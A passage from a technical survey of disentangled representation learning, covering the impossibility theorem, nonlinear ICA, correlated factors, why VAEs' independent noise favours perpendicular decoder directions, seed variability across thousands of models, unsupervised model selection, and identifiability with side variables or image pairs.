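| (0.84, 0.84) | (1, 1) | (1.41, 0) | (0.92, 0.50) |

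Only the second original latent differs between the two rows, but both new latents change. The new latents are still independent and evenly spread over the square, so their total correlation is zero. The penalties in FactorVAE and beta-TCVAE therefore cannot detect this mixture, although they could detect the simpler code u = x + y and v = x − y.

The theorem covers any number of latents d > 1 whose joint density is a product, $p(z)=\prod_i p(z_i)$. It states that there are infinitely many one-to-one functions f, from the possible values of z onto themselves, that meet two conditions:

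$$\frac{\partial f_i(u)}{\partial u_j}\neq 0\;\text{ for all } i,j \text{ and almost every } u,\qquad P(z\le u)=P(f(z)\le u)\;\text{ for all } u$$

Under the first condition, a change in any original latent changes every new one. Under the second, the new latents have the same distribution as the old. The proof follows the same steps as the example:

$$f(u)=F^{-1}\Big(\Phi\big(A\,\Phi^{-1}(F(u))\big)\Big)$$

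Here F uses each latent's cumulative distribution to make it uniform, and Φ⁻¹ then makes it normal. The matrix A is a rotation or reflection with no zero entries. Only A mixes the latents, because every other step acts on one latent at a time. Infinitely many matrices meet the requirements for A.

Now suppose that a method learns a representation that perfectly disentangles z. Another model, with latents f(z), generates the same images with the same probabilities, and the learned representation is entangled with respect to those latents. A method that receives only images cannot tell which model generated them, so it must fail to disentangle the latents of at least one. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues noted in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) that this problem remains even with infinite data, which would be enough for some supervised methods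 to learn the right answer.

The theorem requires a probability density, so it does not apply directly to discrete factors such as shape. However, the earlier example of a generator that draws red and blue squares and circles has the same ambiguity. The theorem also assumes independent latents, but Locatello and colleagues expected a similar result to hold without that assumption.

### The older result from nonlinear ICA

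Researchers in nonlinear ICA had already met this problem. They try to recover independent sources s from data x = f(s), where the mixing function f is smooth and invertible but otherwise unknown. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1998), in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis*, showed that the problem always has infinitely many solutions if f can be any such function. In the annotated list *Publications*, Hyvärinen says their fuller 1999 paper shows that the solution is "highly non-unique" when the data have no temporal structure, and offers a solvable version in which the nonlinearity is strongly restricted.

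The central construction goes back to a paper that the statistician Georges Darmois published in 1952. Take people's heights x₁ and weights x₂, and define a new variable as each person's weight percentile among people of the same height:

$$g(\xi_1,\xi_2)=P(x_2<\xi_2\mid x_1=\xi_1)$$

At every height, these percentiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the percentile is independent of height. Height and the percentile together determine weight, so they qualify as a complete set of independent sources. Starting from weight would give a different set, and so would starting from almost any mixture of height and weight. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls this absurd, since independence alone would let any observed variable count as a source. In a collection of images, the brightness of a single pixel could qualify.

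Hyvärinen and colleagues regard the 1999 result as a slight generalisation of Darmois's construction and the 2019 theorem as a slight variation on it, which is a fair description of the mathematics. Locatello and colleagues acknowledge the earlier work and say that their main novelty is explicitly constructing two sets of latents that are completely entangled with each other. In the height and weight example, by contrast, one of the new variables is still height. The 2019 theorem also suits disentanglement better because it changes only the latents, so it applies to decoders that add noise or produce far more pixels than there are latents, whereas the basic nonlinear ICA model has as many sources as observed variables.

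Hyvärinen and colleagues also point out that many VAEs and GANs make the problem worse by assuming Gaussian latents. The data then cannot determine the rotation of the latents, even if the decoder is limited to linear functions.

### What the theorem leaves open

A learning method can favour one model over others that fit the data equally well. For example, a network may learn some decoders more easily than others, and the process that produced the images may be one of those it learns easily. Locatello and colleagues conclude that success requires both an inductive bias in the model that selects a particular solution and data for which that solution is correct. Zhu and colleagues' preference for visually simple changes is one such bias.

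A bias that suits one purpose may not suit another. In the earlier velocity example, if the horizontal and vertical components are independent normal variables with zero mean and equal spread, then direction and speed are independent too, so independence gives no reason to prefer either pair. Extra information, such as the order of video frames or pairs of related images, can also remove some of the ambiguity.

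### Why correlated factors favour mixed codes

The discussion so far has assumed that the true factors are independent, as they are in the standard image collections, but in most real data they are not. *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of height and foot length. Tall people usually have longer feet, but we can easily imagine either changing without the other, so a disentangled model should store them separately.

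When the true factors are correlated, a VAE with the usual prior cannot give each factor its own latent and also fit the data perfectly, because the prior makes the latents independent. If one latent sets only height and another sets only foot length, the model will generate the two measurements independently and produce too many tall people with small feet. To match the data, at least one latent has to affect both measurements.

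Let h and l be height and foot length, each measured in standard deviations from its average, with a joint normal distribution and a correlation of 0.8. These two latents are independent and standard normal:

$$z_1=\frac{h+l}{\sqrt{3.6}},\qquad z_2=\frac{h-l}{\sqrt{0.4}}$$

The first latent is roughly overall body size, and the second is height relative to foot length. A model with these latents can match the data exactly, but both latents mix the two factors. The best disentangled model would treat h and l as independent, so its distribution of measurements would differ from the true one by the total correlation of h and l, about 0.51 nats. If each picture shows both measurements exactly, the disentangled model assigns the data an average log-probability about 0.51 nats lower per picture than the model that mixes the factors.

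Träuble and colleagues proved more generally that when factors are correlated, only models that mix them can fit the data perfectly, provided a smooth, reversible function can convert the factors into the independent latents of the prior. If the factors are independent, models that separate them can fit equally well. Training a model to fit data with correlated factors may therefore work against disentanglement. However, the proof covers only perfect fits. Real VAEs fit imperfectly, and their extra penalties might still favour separate factors.

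### The study of 4,260 models

Träuble and colleagues tested this by training 4,260 models, of which 2,880 were unsupervised. The unsupervised models came from beta-VAE, AnnealedVAE, FactorVAE, beta-TCVAE and both versions of DIP-VAE, each with six settings and five random seeds. That makes 180 models for each of 16 training sets. In the correlated sets, the values of one pair of factors tended to match. If a and b are the two values, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the probability of a combination was proportional to

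$$e^{-(a-b)^2/(2\sigma^2)}$$

A smaller σ means a stronger correlation. At σ = 0.7, the greatest possible mismatch between the factors, such as the largest object at the smallest viewing angle, is about 36% as likely as a perfect match. At σ = 0.2, it is about 0.0004% as likely.

Träuble and colleagues measured how much a model mixed two factors using a table of how important each latent is for predicting each factor. They linked a factor to a latent whenever the importance exceeded a threshold. The pair's score is the highest threshold at which the links still connected the two factors, so a higher score means the pair is harder to separate. The first number in each cell below is the mean score for the correlated pair, and the second is the median for the other pairs.

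| Images and correlated pair | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | No correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D, size and viewing angle | 0.38 / 0.09 | 0.26 / 0.09 | 0.13 / 0.09 | 0.08 / 0.08 |
| Shapes3D, object colour and size | 0.29 / 0.07 | 0.28 / 0.07 | – | – |
| Shapes3D, object colour and viewing angle | 0.25 / 0.10 | 0.23 / 0.09 | – | – |
| dSprites, rotation and horizontal position | 0.17 / 0.13 | 0.16 / 0.13 | 0.14 / 0.13 | 0.11 / 0.13 |
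| MPI3D, two arm angles | 0.20 / 0.16 | 0.19 / 0.16 | 0.17 / 0.15 | 0.16 / 0.15 |

On Shapes3D, strong correlation clearly made the pair harder to separate, while weak correlation had little effect. The changes on dSprites and MPI3D were much smaller because the models already mixed factors more on those images. Penalising dependence between latents did not prevent the problem. For example, beta-TCVAE's score for mixing size and viewing angle on Shapes3D rose from 0.05 without correlation to 0.41 at σ = 0.2.

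The mixed codes also had the form expected from the height and foot length example. In the Shapes3D model with the best DCI score at σ = 0.2, one latent changed size and viewing angle together along the main line of the correlation, and another changed them in opposite directions across that line. The standard disentanglement scores, which average over all the factors, were not enough to reveal this mixing.

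Despite the mixing, this model could reconstruct objects whose size and viewing angle had almost never occurred together in training, and the codes for these objects extended the grid that the training images formed in the latent space. This suggests that the model had learned both factors but had placed them along the wrong axes.

### Repair with a few labels

If the only problem is the choice of axes, a few labels should correct it. Träuble and colleagues used the labels to find the two latents most important for the correlated factors, then fitted a linear regression to predict the factors from those latents and replaced the latents with the predictions. In the height and foot length example, the regression would recover h = 0.95z₁ + 0.32z₂ and l = 0.95z₁ − 0.32z₂.

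At σ = 0.2, the average score for size and viewing angle fell from 0.38 to 0.17 with 100 labelled images. With 10,000, it fell only to 0.15, still above the 0.07 typical of other pairs. At σ = 0.4, the score fell from 0.26 to 0.10 with 100 labelled images, and more labels made no difference.

Linear regression failed when the correlated factors were spread over more than two latents, or when a factor such as colour had no natural order. A small neural network did better in those cases. The other 1,380 models in the study trained on pairs of images that differed in one factor, and they often separated the factors perfectly despite the correlation.

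### Requiring only that every combination be possible

Other researchers have tried to avoid labels by dropping the assumption that factors are independent. *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support* (Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2022) describes two attempts from 2020. One modelled the dependence with a mixture of Gaussian distributions, but required the number of components to be specified in advance. The other relied on the geometry of the data and worked poorly in high-dimensional spaces and on new images.

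Roth and colleagues replace independence with a weaker condition on the support of the latents, which is the set of values that have nonzero probability. If S_j is the set of values that latent j takes, the full support S must contain every combination of them:

$$S=S_1\times\dots\times S_k$$

Cows usually stand on grass and camels on sand, so animal and background are not independent. But a cow can stand on sand, so their support can still meet this condition. The condition fails when some combinations are impossible, as when the positions of a lamp and a pendulum determine where the pendulum's shadow falls.

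Yixin Wang and Michael Jordan derived the same support condition in 2021 from the causal account that Suter and colleagues published in 2019. In that account, factors can be correlated because they share a hidden cause, even though none of them affects another. Age, for example, influences both height and foot length. Wang and Jordan also derived a training penalty similar to the one Roth and colleagues later developed independently.

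The penalty that Roth and colleagues use considers two latents at a time. For each pair, it forms every combination of the values found in a batch of images and measures how far the most isolated combination lies from any actual code:

$$\sum_{i<j}\;\max_{z\in Z_i\times Z_j}\;\min_{z'\in Z_{ij}}\;d(z,z')$$

Here Z_i is the set of values of latent i in the batch, Z_ij is the set of pairs of values that latents i and j take together in the batch, and d is the distance between two points. If the batch contains only the codes (0, 0) and (1, 1), the missing combinations (0, 1) and (1, 0) are each a distance of 1 from the nearest code, so the penalty is 1. Adding one image at each missing combination reduces the penalty to zero, however many images there are at (0, 0) and (1, 1). If there are more images at those two codes, the latents are still correlated, and a total correlation penalty would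 push the model to remove that correlation. Roth and colleagues found that applying their penalty to pairs of latents worked and scaled much better than applying it to all the latents at once.

The support penalty discourages the mixed codes that Träuble and colleagues found. If size and viewing angle fill a square, latents that follow its diagonals turn the square into a diamond and leave the corners of the surrounding box empty. But the impossibility theorem still applies. The theorem's function f mixes the factors while mapping the square onto itself, so the mixed latents still cover every combination. Roth and colleagues acknowledge that their method also relies on the inductive biases of the encoder and decoder.

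They trained more than 20,000 models, using the support penalty either instead of beta-VAE's KL term or alongside it. The table gives median DCI disentanglement out of 100, measured on test images with independent factors. Each method uses the best settings found for it.

| Images | Correlation in training | Beta-VAE | Support penalty alone | Beta-VAE with support penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | None | 70.7 | 78.3 | 91.2 |
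| Shapes3D | One pair | 71.6 | 77.8 | 80.9 |
| Shapes3D | One factor with all the others | 38.0 | 46.2 | 63.5 |
| dSprites | None | 32.2 | 34.9 | 49.9 |
| dSprites | One pair | 9.5 | 13.6 | 19.7 |
| dSprites | One factor with all the others | 11.4 | 15.1 | 15.8 |
| MPI3D | None | 25.6 | 32.8 | 32.8 |
| MPI3D | One pair | 20.5 | 28.4 | 28.4 |
| MPI3D | One factor with all the others | 11.8 | 16.1 | 16.1 |

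The support penalty improved the score in every row, including those for uncorrelated data. The last two columns are identical for MPI3D because the best weight on the KL term there was zero. Correlation still lowered scores considerably. When one factor was correlated with all the others, the best scores in the table for dSprites and MPI3D were only about 16 out of 100, so the latents remained heavily mixed.

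## Why do variational autoencoders sometimes find the factors anyway, and how reliably?

VAEs can find the factors because their encoders add noise to each latent independently, and this noise harms reconstruction less when the latents align with some directions in the data than with others. On the standard image datasets, those directions often match the labelled factors. But small changes to the images can destroy the match, and training runs that differ only in their random seed can get very different disentanglement scores.

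### What rotation changes in a real VAE

The rotation that mixed a disc's size and brightness left the distribution of images unchanged. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018) point out in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* that the ELBO also stays the same, as long as the encoder's output distribution rotates with the latents. This ideal objective therefore doesn't explain why a trained VAE's latents should line up with single factors.

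Real encoders can't rotate their output freely, because they add noise to each latent independently. With two latents, the likely codes for a picture form an ellipse whose axes run parallel to the latent axes. Turning the latents by 45 degrees would require a tilted ellipse, which the encoder cannot produce. VAE designers seem to have chosen independent noise because it simplifies the computation, which is why Rolínek and colleagues call its effect on disentanglement an accident.

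### A decoder with two latents

Rolínek and colleagues illustrate the effect with a linear decoder that turns two latents, x and y, into three output numbers:

$$(x,y)\;\mapsto\;(4x+y,\;-3x+y,\;5x-y)$$

Suppose the encoder adds noise with standard deviations σ_x and σ_y. Because the two noises are independent, the average squared error they cause in the output is

$$(4^2+3^2+5^2)\,\sigma_x^2+(1^2+1^2+1^2)\,\sigma_y^2=50\sigma_x^2+3\sigma_y^2$$

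The encoder cannot set both noise levels to zero, because reducing the noise increases the KL term. For a latent with little noise, the part of the KL term that depends on the noise is close to −½ log σ², so fixing the total KL also fixes the product p = σ_xσ_y. The smallest possible error is then 2√(50 × 3) p, or about 24.5p. The encoder reaches it by giving x much less noise than y, because noise in x increases the error more.

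If we rotate the latents by 45 degrees and let the decoder undo the rotation, the new decoder can produce exactly the same outputs, but the error caused by noise becomes 30.5σ_x² + 22.5σ_y². Its minimum is about 52.4p, more than twice that of the unrotated code at the same KL divergence. The error is larger because both latents now affect the output strongly, so the encoder can no longer use less precision for an unimportant one.

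The same reasoning identifies the best rotation. Each latent has a column of numbers that gives its effect on the output, here (4, −3, 5) and (1, 1, −1). The smallest error is proportional to the product of the two columns' lengths. Rotating the latents changes these lengths but not the area of the parallelogram the columns span, and for a given area the product is smallest when the columns are perpendicular. The original columns are about 109 degrees apart. Rotating the latents by about 5 degrees makes the columns perpendicular and reduces the error to about 23.2p. If x and y were the true factors, the VAE would come close to them but not recover them exactly.

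Perpendicular columns also connect VAEs with principal component analysis (PCA), whose directions are perpendicular too. *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures* (Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius, 2021) proved that, under a simplified VAE objective, the latents of a linear VAE line up with the principal components, up to order and sign.

### From the linear case to images

An image decoder is nearly linear over a small enough range, where it can be described by its Jacobian matrix. Column j of this matrix records how every pixel changes when latent j changes slightly. Rolínek and colleagues proved that the best solutions to a simplified version of the training problem have perpendicular Jacobian columns at every training image. The proof assumes what they call the polarised regime, in which some latents carry precise information and the decoder ignores the others, which are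 almost pure noise. The corresponding approximation to the KL term stayed within 3% of its true value for at least 90% of training on all five datasets they tried. *Disentanglement by means of action-induced representations* (Muñoz-Gil, Poulsen Nautrup and colleagues, 2026) still uses this division of the latents to design VAEs for physics experiments.

Perpendicular columns help only if the true factors change the picture in roughly perpendicular ways, as they often do in simple images. For example, moving a square sideways changes the pixels along its left and right edges, while moving it up or down changes those along its top and bottom. The factors should also differ in the size of their effects. Duan, Matthey and colleagues (2019) note in *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning* that moving a shape typically changes more pixels than resizing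 it.

To test this explanation, Rolínek and colleagues trained a version of beta-VAE whose encoder could add correlated noise, which removes the preference for any rotation. The table gives results on dSprites. The disentanglement score is a variant of MIG, and the last column shows how far the Jacobian's columns are from perpendicular.

| Model | Disentanglement score | Distance from perpendicular |
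|---|---|---|
| Beta-VAE, independent noise | 0.33 | 0.76 |
| Plain VAE, independent noise | 0.21 | 1.08 |
| Beta-VAE, correlated noise allowed | 0.12 | 1.73 |
| Autoencoder with no noise | 0.09 | 1.62 |
| Random decoder | – | 1.86 |

Allowing correlated noise removed most of beta-VAE's advantage over an ordinary autoencoder. Among repeated runs of the same beta-VAE, those with columns closer to perpendicular scored higher. These results are good evidence that independent noise matters, but even the best average score was only 0.33.

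### How far the theory goes

Kumar and Poole (2020), in *On Implicit Regularization in β-VAEs*, worked out when independent noise determines a single rotation of the latents. If every latent has a different amount of noise, only rotations or reflections that reorder the latents or flip their signs keep the noise independent. If two latents have equal noise, the encoder can rotate that pair freely without increasing the loss. Two latents can have equal noise when one moves a round spot across the picture and the other moves it equally far up, since any other pair of perpendicular directions would work as well.

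Kumar and Poole argue that the mixing used to prove the impossibility theorem would therefore usually change a VAE's training objective, even though it leaves the distribution of images unchanged. The theorem still holds, because it allows for inductive biases and independent noise is one of them. Even if training favours a single solution, that solution may be wrong, because training favours perpendicular columns whether or not the true factors have them.

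*Embrace the Gap*, from 2022, goes further by connecting the VAE objective with independent mechanism analysis, a theory that favours perpendicular columns as a way to make nonlinear ICA solvable. The full claim is in the title of *Embrace the Gap* (2022), which states that VAEs perform this analysis. Allen (2024), in *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation*, reports discrepancies in that work and starts instead from an exact equation for the encoder's best noise. If Σ is the covariance of the noise for an image x, g is the decoder and s² is the variance that the model assumes for each pixel, then

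$$\Sigma^{-1}=I+\frac{1}{\beta s^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\Big[J^\top J-(x-g(z))^\top H\Big]$$

Here J is the Jacobian and H contains the decoder's second derivatives. The off-diagonal entries of JᵀJ are zero when the columns of J are perpendicular. Independent noise makes Σ diagonal, so training favours decoders for which the bracketed expression is also diagonal.

Allen defines disentanglement as a split of the distribution of generated images into independent parts, one per latent, and proves that it requires two conditions. The columns of the decoder's Jacobian must be perpendicular, and how much a latent changes the image must not depend on the values of the other latents. If both hold, the model matches the data exactly, and some further technical conditions are met, the factors are identifiable up to order and sign.

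These conditions are strict enough that the recorded factors in dSprites fail the second one. Moving a large shape changes more pixels than moving a small one, so the effect of position depends on size. Allen's identifiability result therefore covers a particular class of factors, and people may care about others.

The equation also suggests why VAEs are unreliable. It constrains the bracket only on average over the noise, and only for codes the encoder uses. The two terms in the bracket can also offset each other without either being diagonal. A larger β spreads the noise over a wider region, so the constraint applies to more of the latent space, which may be why beta-VAE separates factors better than a plain VAE.

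In Allen's experiments on dSprites, disentanglement averaged over five runs broadly rose with β when the noise was independent, but showed no clear trend when the noise could be correlated. Starting with β = 1 and reducing it to 0.001 during training gave sharp reconstructions and good disentanglement.

Independent noise also prevents an encoder from representing some kinds of uncertainty correctly. Suppose a grey patch could be a pale surface in dim light or a dark surface in bright light. Even if surface and lighting are independent across the dataset, they are linked once the patch's brightness is known, because a paler surface implies dimmer light. Independent noise cannot capture that link. *A Closer Look at Disentangling in β-VAE* (Sikka, Zhong and colleagues, 2019) analysed a linear model with this mismatch and found that the latents were most accurate at an intermediate β and became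 less accurate above it. Tests on synthetic images of digits gave the same result.

Researchers still disagree about how much of this applies to real networks. Bhowal, Soni and Rambhatla (2024), in *Why do Variational Autoencoders Really Promote Disentanglement?*, say that experiments had tested the PCA explanation only for linear VAEs and that its theoretical justification was still open. The first criticism seems too strong, since Rolínek and colleagues also measured perpendicularity in nonlinear networks. The second is fairer, because Rolínek and colleagues' proof relies on a local linear approximation and a simplified objective. Bhowal and colleagues instead analyse the linear and nonlinear parts of the networks separately, but Allen objects that there is no unique way to divide a function into such parts.

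### Changing the images but not the factors

If VAEs succeed because the factors happen to match the preferred directions, a small change to the images should be able to break the match. Zietlow and colleagues tested this in three steps:

1. They trained beta-VAE repeatedly and kept the runs with the highest and lowest MIG, one well separated and the other badly mixed.
2. They trained another network to add a faint pattern to each image. The pattern made the images easier to reconstruct from the mixed code and harder to reconstruct from the separated one.
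3. They applied the patterns to the whole dataset and trained new models on it.

The pattern depended only on the image's true factors, so the same factors still generated the data. No pixel changed by more than 0.1 on dSprites or 0.175 on Shapes3D, where pixel values normally run from 0 to 1. As a control, Zietlow and colleagues added random noise of the same maximum size to the original images. The table gives the average MIG over ten runs.

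| Method | dSprites | dSprites, altered | dSprites, noise | Shapes3D | Shapes3D, altered | Shapes3D, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta-VAE | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| FactorVAE | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| Beta-TCVAE | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| SlowVAE | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| PCL | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

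The Shapes3D results are the most convincing, because the designed patterns cut every VAE's score by more than half while random noise did no harm. On dSprites, noise alone also lowered the scores, and it lowered FactorVAE's more than the designed patterns did. Zietlow and colleagues explain that some dSprites factors, such as rotation, change so few pixels that noise can hide them.

The last two methods in the table learn from sequences of images. SlowVAE is a VAE that assumes few factors change from one image to the next, and it can provably identify the factors when its assumptions hold. Its score still fell sharply on the altered images, so much of its success on the original images must have come from the same fortunate match. PCL (permutation contrastive learning) also relies on the order of the images but is not a VAE. The patterns did not lower its score, so the altered images still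 contained enough information to find the factors.

Retuning the VAEs did not solve the problem. Much stronger penalties recovered some of the loss, but mainly in models left with too few active latents to encode every factor.

A high score on dSprites or Shapes3D therefore depends partly on the images. It shows that the directions a VAE tends to learn suit those images, but not that the method can find factors in general. Zietlow and colleagues used the true factors to design their patterns so that VAEs would fail, so the experiment does not predict how VAEs will perform on natural images. They leave open whether photographs have the structure that helps VAEs.

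*Overlooked Implications of the Reconstruction Loss for VAE Disentanglement* (2022) emphasises the reconstruction term. When a shape moves by one pixel, the pixel-by-pixel difference between the old and new images is small, and it grows as the shape moves further. Distances between images therefore happen to follow the recorded factors. The paper describes datasets where this does not hold, and shows that a different reconstruction loss can help VAEs find the factors again.

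It also concludes that neither the KL term nor special features of the algorithm cause disentanglement. That conclusion is too strong, because Rolínek and colleagues lowered the disentanglement score on the same images just by allowing correlated noise. Independent noise gives the VAE preferred directions, and the images and reconstruction loss determine whether those directions match the factors.

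### A study of more than 14,000 models

Locatello and colleagues ran the largest test of how reliably VAEs find the factors. They trained the same six methods that Träuble and colleagues later used, each at six penalty strengths. For each strength they used 50 random seeds, the numbers that determine a network's initial weights and other random choices in training. They repeated this on eight datasets: the five standard collections and three variants of dSprites, with coloured shapes, noisy backgrounds, or backgrounds taken from Edvard Munch's painting *The Scream*. This produced 14,400 models, which would take a single graphics processor almost three years to train and evaluate.

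Every model had ten latents and the same network design and training settings, so the comparison isolated the effect of the objective. No method consistently did best, and their ranges of scores overlapped heavily. A lucky run with a poor penalty strength often beat an unlucky run with a good one.

Locatello and colleagues then measured how much of the variation in scores they could predict from each choice. On average, the objective alone explained 37% of the variance, and the objective and penalty strength together explained 59%. The remaining 41% was due to the random seed, which therefore accounted for slightly more of the variation than the objective did.

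These percentages depend on which penalty strengths the study tested. Including more poor settings would have made strength look more important. Locatello and colleagues fixed the range before seeing the results, so they acknowledge that some methods might have done better with other values. But a better range would not remove the differences between seeds.

Meeting a penalty's target also did not guarantee a good representation. The means of AnnealedVAE's latents had very high total correlation, as did those of beta-VAE and beta-TCVAE under strong penalties. When Locatello and colleagues instead measured mutual information, which also detects nonlinear dependence, they found that it increased for both the means and the samples in DIP-VAE-I, which had seemed to be the exception. They attribute this to the method's requirement that every latent's mean have a variance of 1.

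### Choosing a model without labels

Variation between runs would matter less if users could tell which runs had disentangled the factors well. Locatello and colleagues checked whether users could do this without labels, using reconstruction error, the KL term, the ELBO or the total correlation of the sampled latents. Some of these correlated with disentanglement on some datasets, but none did so consistently.

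Another option is to tune a method on a labelled dataset, such as dSprites, and use the same settings on new images. To test this, Locatello and colleagues picked a dataset, a disentanglement score and a seed at random, then found the method and strength that did best. They compared that choice with a random one on a new seed, and repeated this 10,000 times. The table shows how often the tuned choice did at least as well as the random one.

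| | Same dataset | Different dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Same score | 81.9% | 59.6% |
| Different score | 62.1% | 52.7% |

Random guessing would get slightly more than 50%, because ties count as successes. Tuning clearly helps on the labelled dataset, but almost all of the benefit disappears when both the dataset and the score change. Settings transferred well between dSprites and its coloured version, but not between the other datasets. Even with a setting that transfers, the user would not know which seeds had worked.

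### Do the runs agree?

Duan and colleagues' solution, Unsupervised Disentanglement Ranking (UDR), compares trained models with one another. They assume that disentangled models of the same data are alike, while each entangled model mixes the factors in its own way. Rolínek and colleagues' account gives a reason to expect disentangled models to be alike, since successful VAEs should settle on the same directions, apart from order and sign. Lin and colleagues made a similar assumption in ModelCentrality, which they used to choose among GANs.

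UDR trains models with several seeds at each setting and encodes the same images with each model. For every pair of models, it measures how strongly each latent in one corresponds to each latent in the other, ignoring latents that carry almost no information. Each latent contributes its strongest match squared, divided by the sum of all its matches, and the pair's score is the average contribution. If two models have the same two latents in a different order, the score is 1. If one model's latents are rotated by 45 degrees relative to the other's, each match is about 0.71 and the score is 0.71²/(0.71 + 0.71), or about 0.35. A model's final score is the median of its pair scores.

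Duan and colleagues tested UDR on 5,400 models, including models from the Locatello study. Its rankings had an average correlation of 0.54 with those from four label-based scores, or 0.60 when they also compared models across different settings. The label-based scores' average correlation with one another was only slightly higher, at 0.67. In a test with beta-VAE on dSprites, even five comparisons per model gave a useful ranking.

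Another advantage of UDR over label-based scores is that it does not require a single correct set of factors. If all the models describe colour by hue and saturation but the experimenter recorded red, green and blue, the mismatch does not lower their UDR scores.

The method has several weaknesses, most of which Duan and colleagues acknowledge:

- It cannot find a single good model among many bad ones, because the good model has nothing to agree with.
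- It does not penalise missing factors. Models that encode only some of the factors often score higher than models that encode them all.
- It requires many training runs, which can be expensive for large models.
- It assumes that each factor has a natural order, which is not true of shape.

Runs could also agree without having separated the factors. If a mixed code fits the images better, as it does for Zietlow and colleagues' altered images, different runs could all learn the same mixture and receive high scores. Correlated factors could have the same effect, since they also make mixed codes fit better. UDR is therefore best at detecting unlucky runs on data that suit VAEs, but it can't show whether the data suit them.

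Locatello and colleagues accepted that UDR may help find stable settings but still considered the selection problem unsolved. *Evaluating Disentanglement in Generative Models Without Knowledge of Latent Factors* (2022) also called the problem open and proposed another label-free ranking, which correlated well with performance on downstream tasks.

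## What extra data or built-in structure makes the factors recoverable?

The factors can become recoverable when the training data contain more than unrelated single images, or when the model cannot represent solutions that mix the factors. The extra data can be a side variable recorded with each image, pairs or sequences in which few factors change, or a small number of labels. Several of these approaches are supported by proofs, but researchers have tested the assumptions mostly on synthetic data.

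### A side variable that changes the latents

Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, proved that a VAE is unidentifiable whenever its prior is the same for every image. Their alternative, iVAE, lets the prior depend on an observed side variable u. This could be the time of a recording, or the sound that accompanies a video. *Learning Causal Representations of Single Cells via Sparse Mechanism Shift Modeling* (2022) gives class labels as another example. The latents only have to be independent once u is known:

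$$p(z|u)=\prod_i p(z_i|u)$$

The ELBO stays the same except that p(z|u) replaces the prior and the encoder also receives u.

The discs that vary in size and brightness show why this helps. Suppose they come in two equally large batches. In the first, size has a standard deviation of 2 and brightness a standard deviation of 1, and in the second, these are swapped. Rotating the latents by 45 degrees gives a correlation of −0.6 in the first batch and 0.6 in the second. The correlations cancel when the batches are pooled, but a model that is given each disc's batch can detect them and reject the rotated latents.

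Ruling out nonlinear mixtures requires more values of u. If there are n latents and u can change k parameters of each one's distribution, the theorem requires nk + 1 distinct values, according to *Covariate-informed Representation Learning to Prevent Posterior Collapse of iVAE* (2022). Two normal latents whose means and variances both change therefore require five values. The values must also affect the latents in sufficiently different ways, so the guarantee fails if u has no effect on one of them.

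According to *I Don't Need u* (2021), the guarantee holds for a trained iVAE only with unlimited data, an infinitely flexible decoder, an encoder that can represent the true distribution of latents for each image, and training that finds the best solution. In practice, an iVAE can suffer posterior collapse, in which the encoder's output matches p(z|u) and adds nothing about the individual image.

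Side variables u, such as timestamps, are easy to find outside synthetic images, but the assumption that the factors are independent given u is harder to justify. For example, age partly explains why height and foot length are correlated, but among adults of the same age, taller people still tend to have longer feet.

### Pairs that share most of their factors

In two nearby frames from a video of a robot arm, some joints have moved and others have not. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Locatello, Poole and colleagues, 2020) used such pairs without recording which factors had changed. Its model draws all the factors for the first image, then redraws k of them for the second. The paper proved that if k is known and fixed, the factors are continuous, and the decoder is smooth and invertible, any model that matches the distribution of pairs must be disentangled, meaning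 that each latent corresponds to exactly one factor. The latents can come in any order, and each can be any one-to-one function of its factor.

The theorem also requires that, for every factor, two pairs can have that factor as the only one shared in both. This is impossible when very few factors change. MPI3D has seven factors, so if only one changes in each pair, any two pairs have at least five shared factors in common. The condition can hold only if three or more factors change. Yet the algorithm did better on MPI3D when fewer factors changed, so the theorem does not account for its best results.

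The algorithm, Ada-GVAE (adaptive group VAE), has to guess which latents a pair shares:

1. Encode both images, which gives each latent a mean and a variance for each image.
2. For each latent i, compute the KL divergence δ_i between its two distributions.
3. Set a threshold halfway between the largest and smallest divergences, $\tau=\tfrac12(\max_i\delta_i+\min_i\delta_i)$.
4. Treat every latent below the threshold as shared, and replace its two distributions with a single one that has their average mean and average variance.
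5. Decode both images from the resulting codes and train on the sum of their beta-VAE objectives.

This invented example has four latents, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. When both standard deviations equal σ, the divergence is the squared difference between the means, divided by 2σ².

| Latent | Mean, first image | Mean, second image | Divergence | Means used for decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
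| 1 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.02 | 0.51 and 0.51 |
| 2 | −1.00 | −0.90 | 0.50 | −0.95 and −0.95 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 1.10 | 32 | 0.30 and 1.10 |
| 4 | −0.20 | −0.16 | 0.08 | −0.18 and −0.18 |

The threshold is 16.01, so only the third latent keeps separate values, and it must encode every difference between the images. If only one factor has changed but the code spreads it over two latents, averaging either latent loses part of the change and worsens the reconstructions. Training therefore favours codes in which a change to one factor moves one latent.

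The threshold can be wrong when factors change by different amounts. If a second factor had changed and moved the fourth latent by 0.4, that latent's divergence would be 8, and the algorithm would average it as though the factor hadn't changed. The rule can therefore miscount the changes even when the encoder is disentangled, although Locatello and colleagues remark that it always finds the right number in that case.

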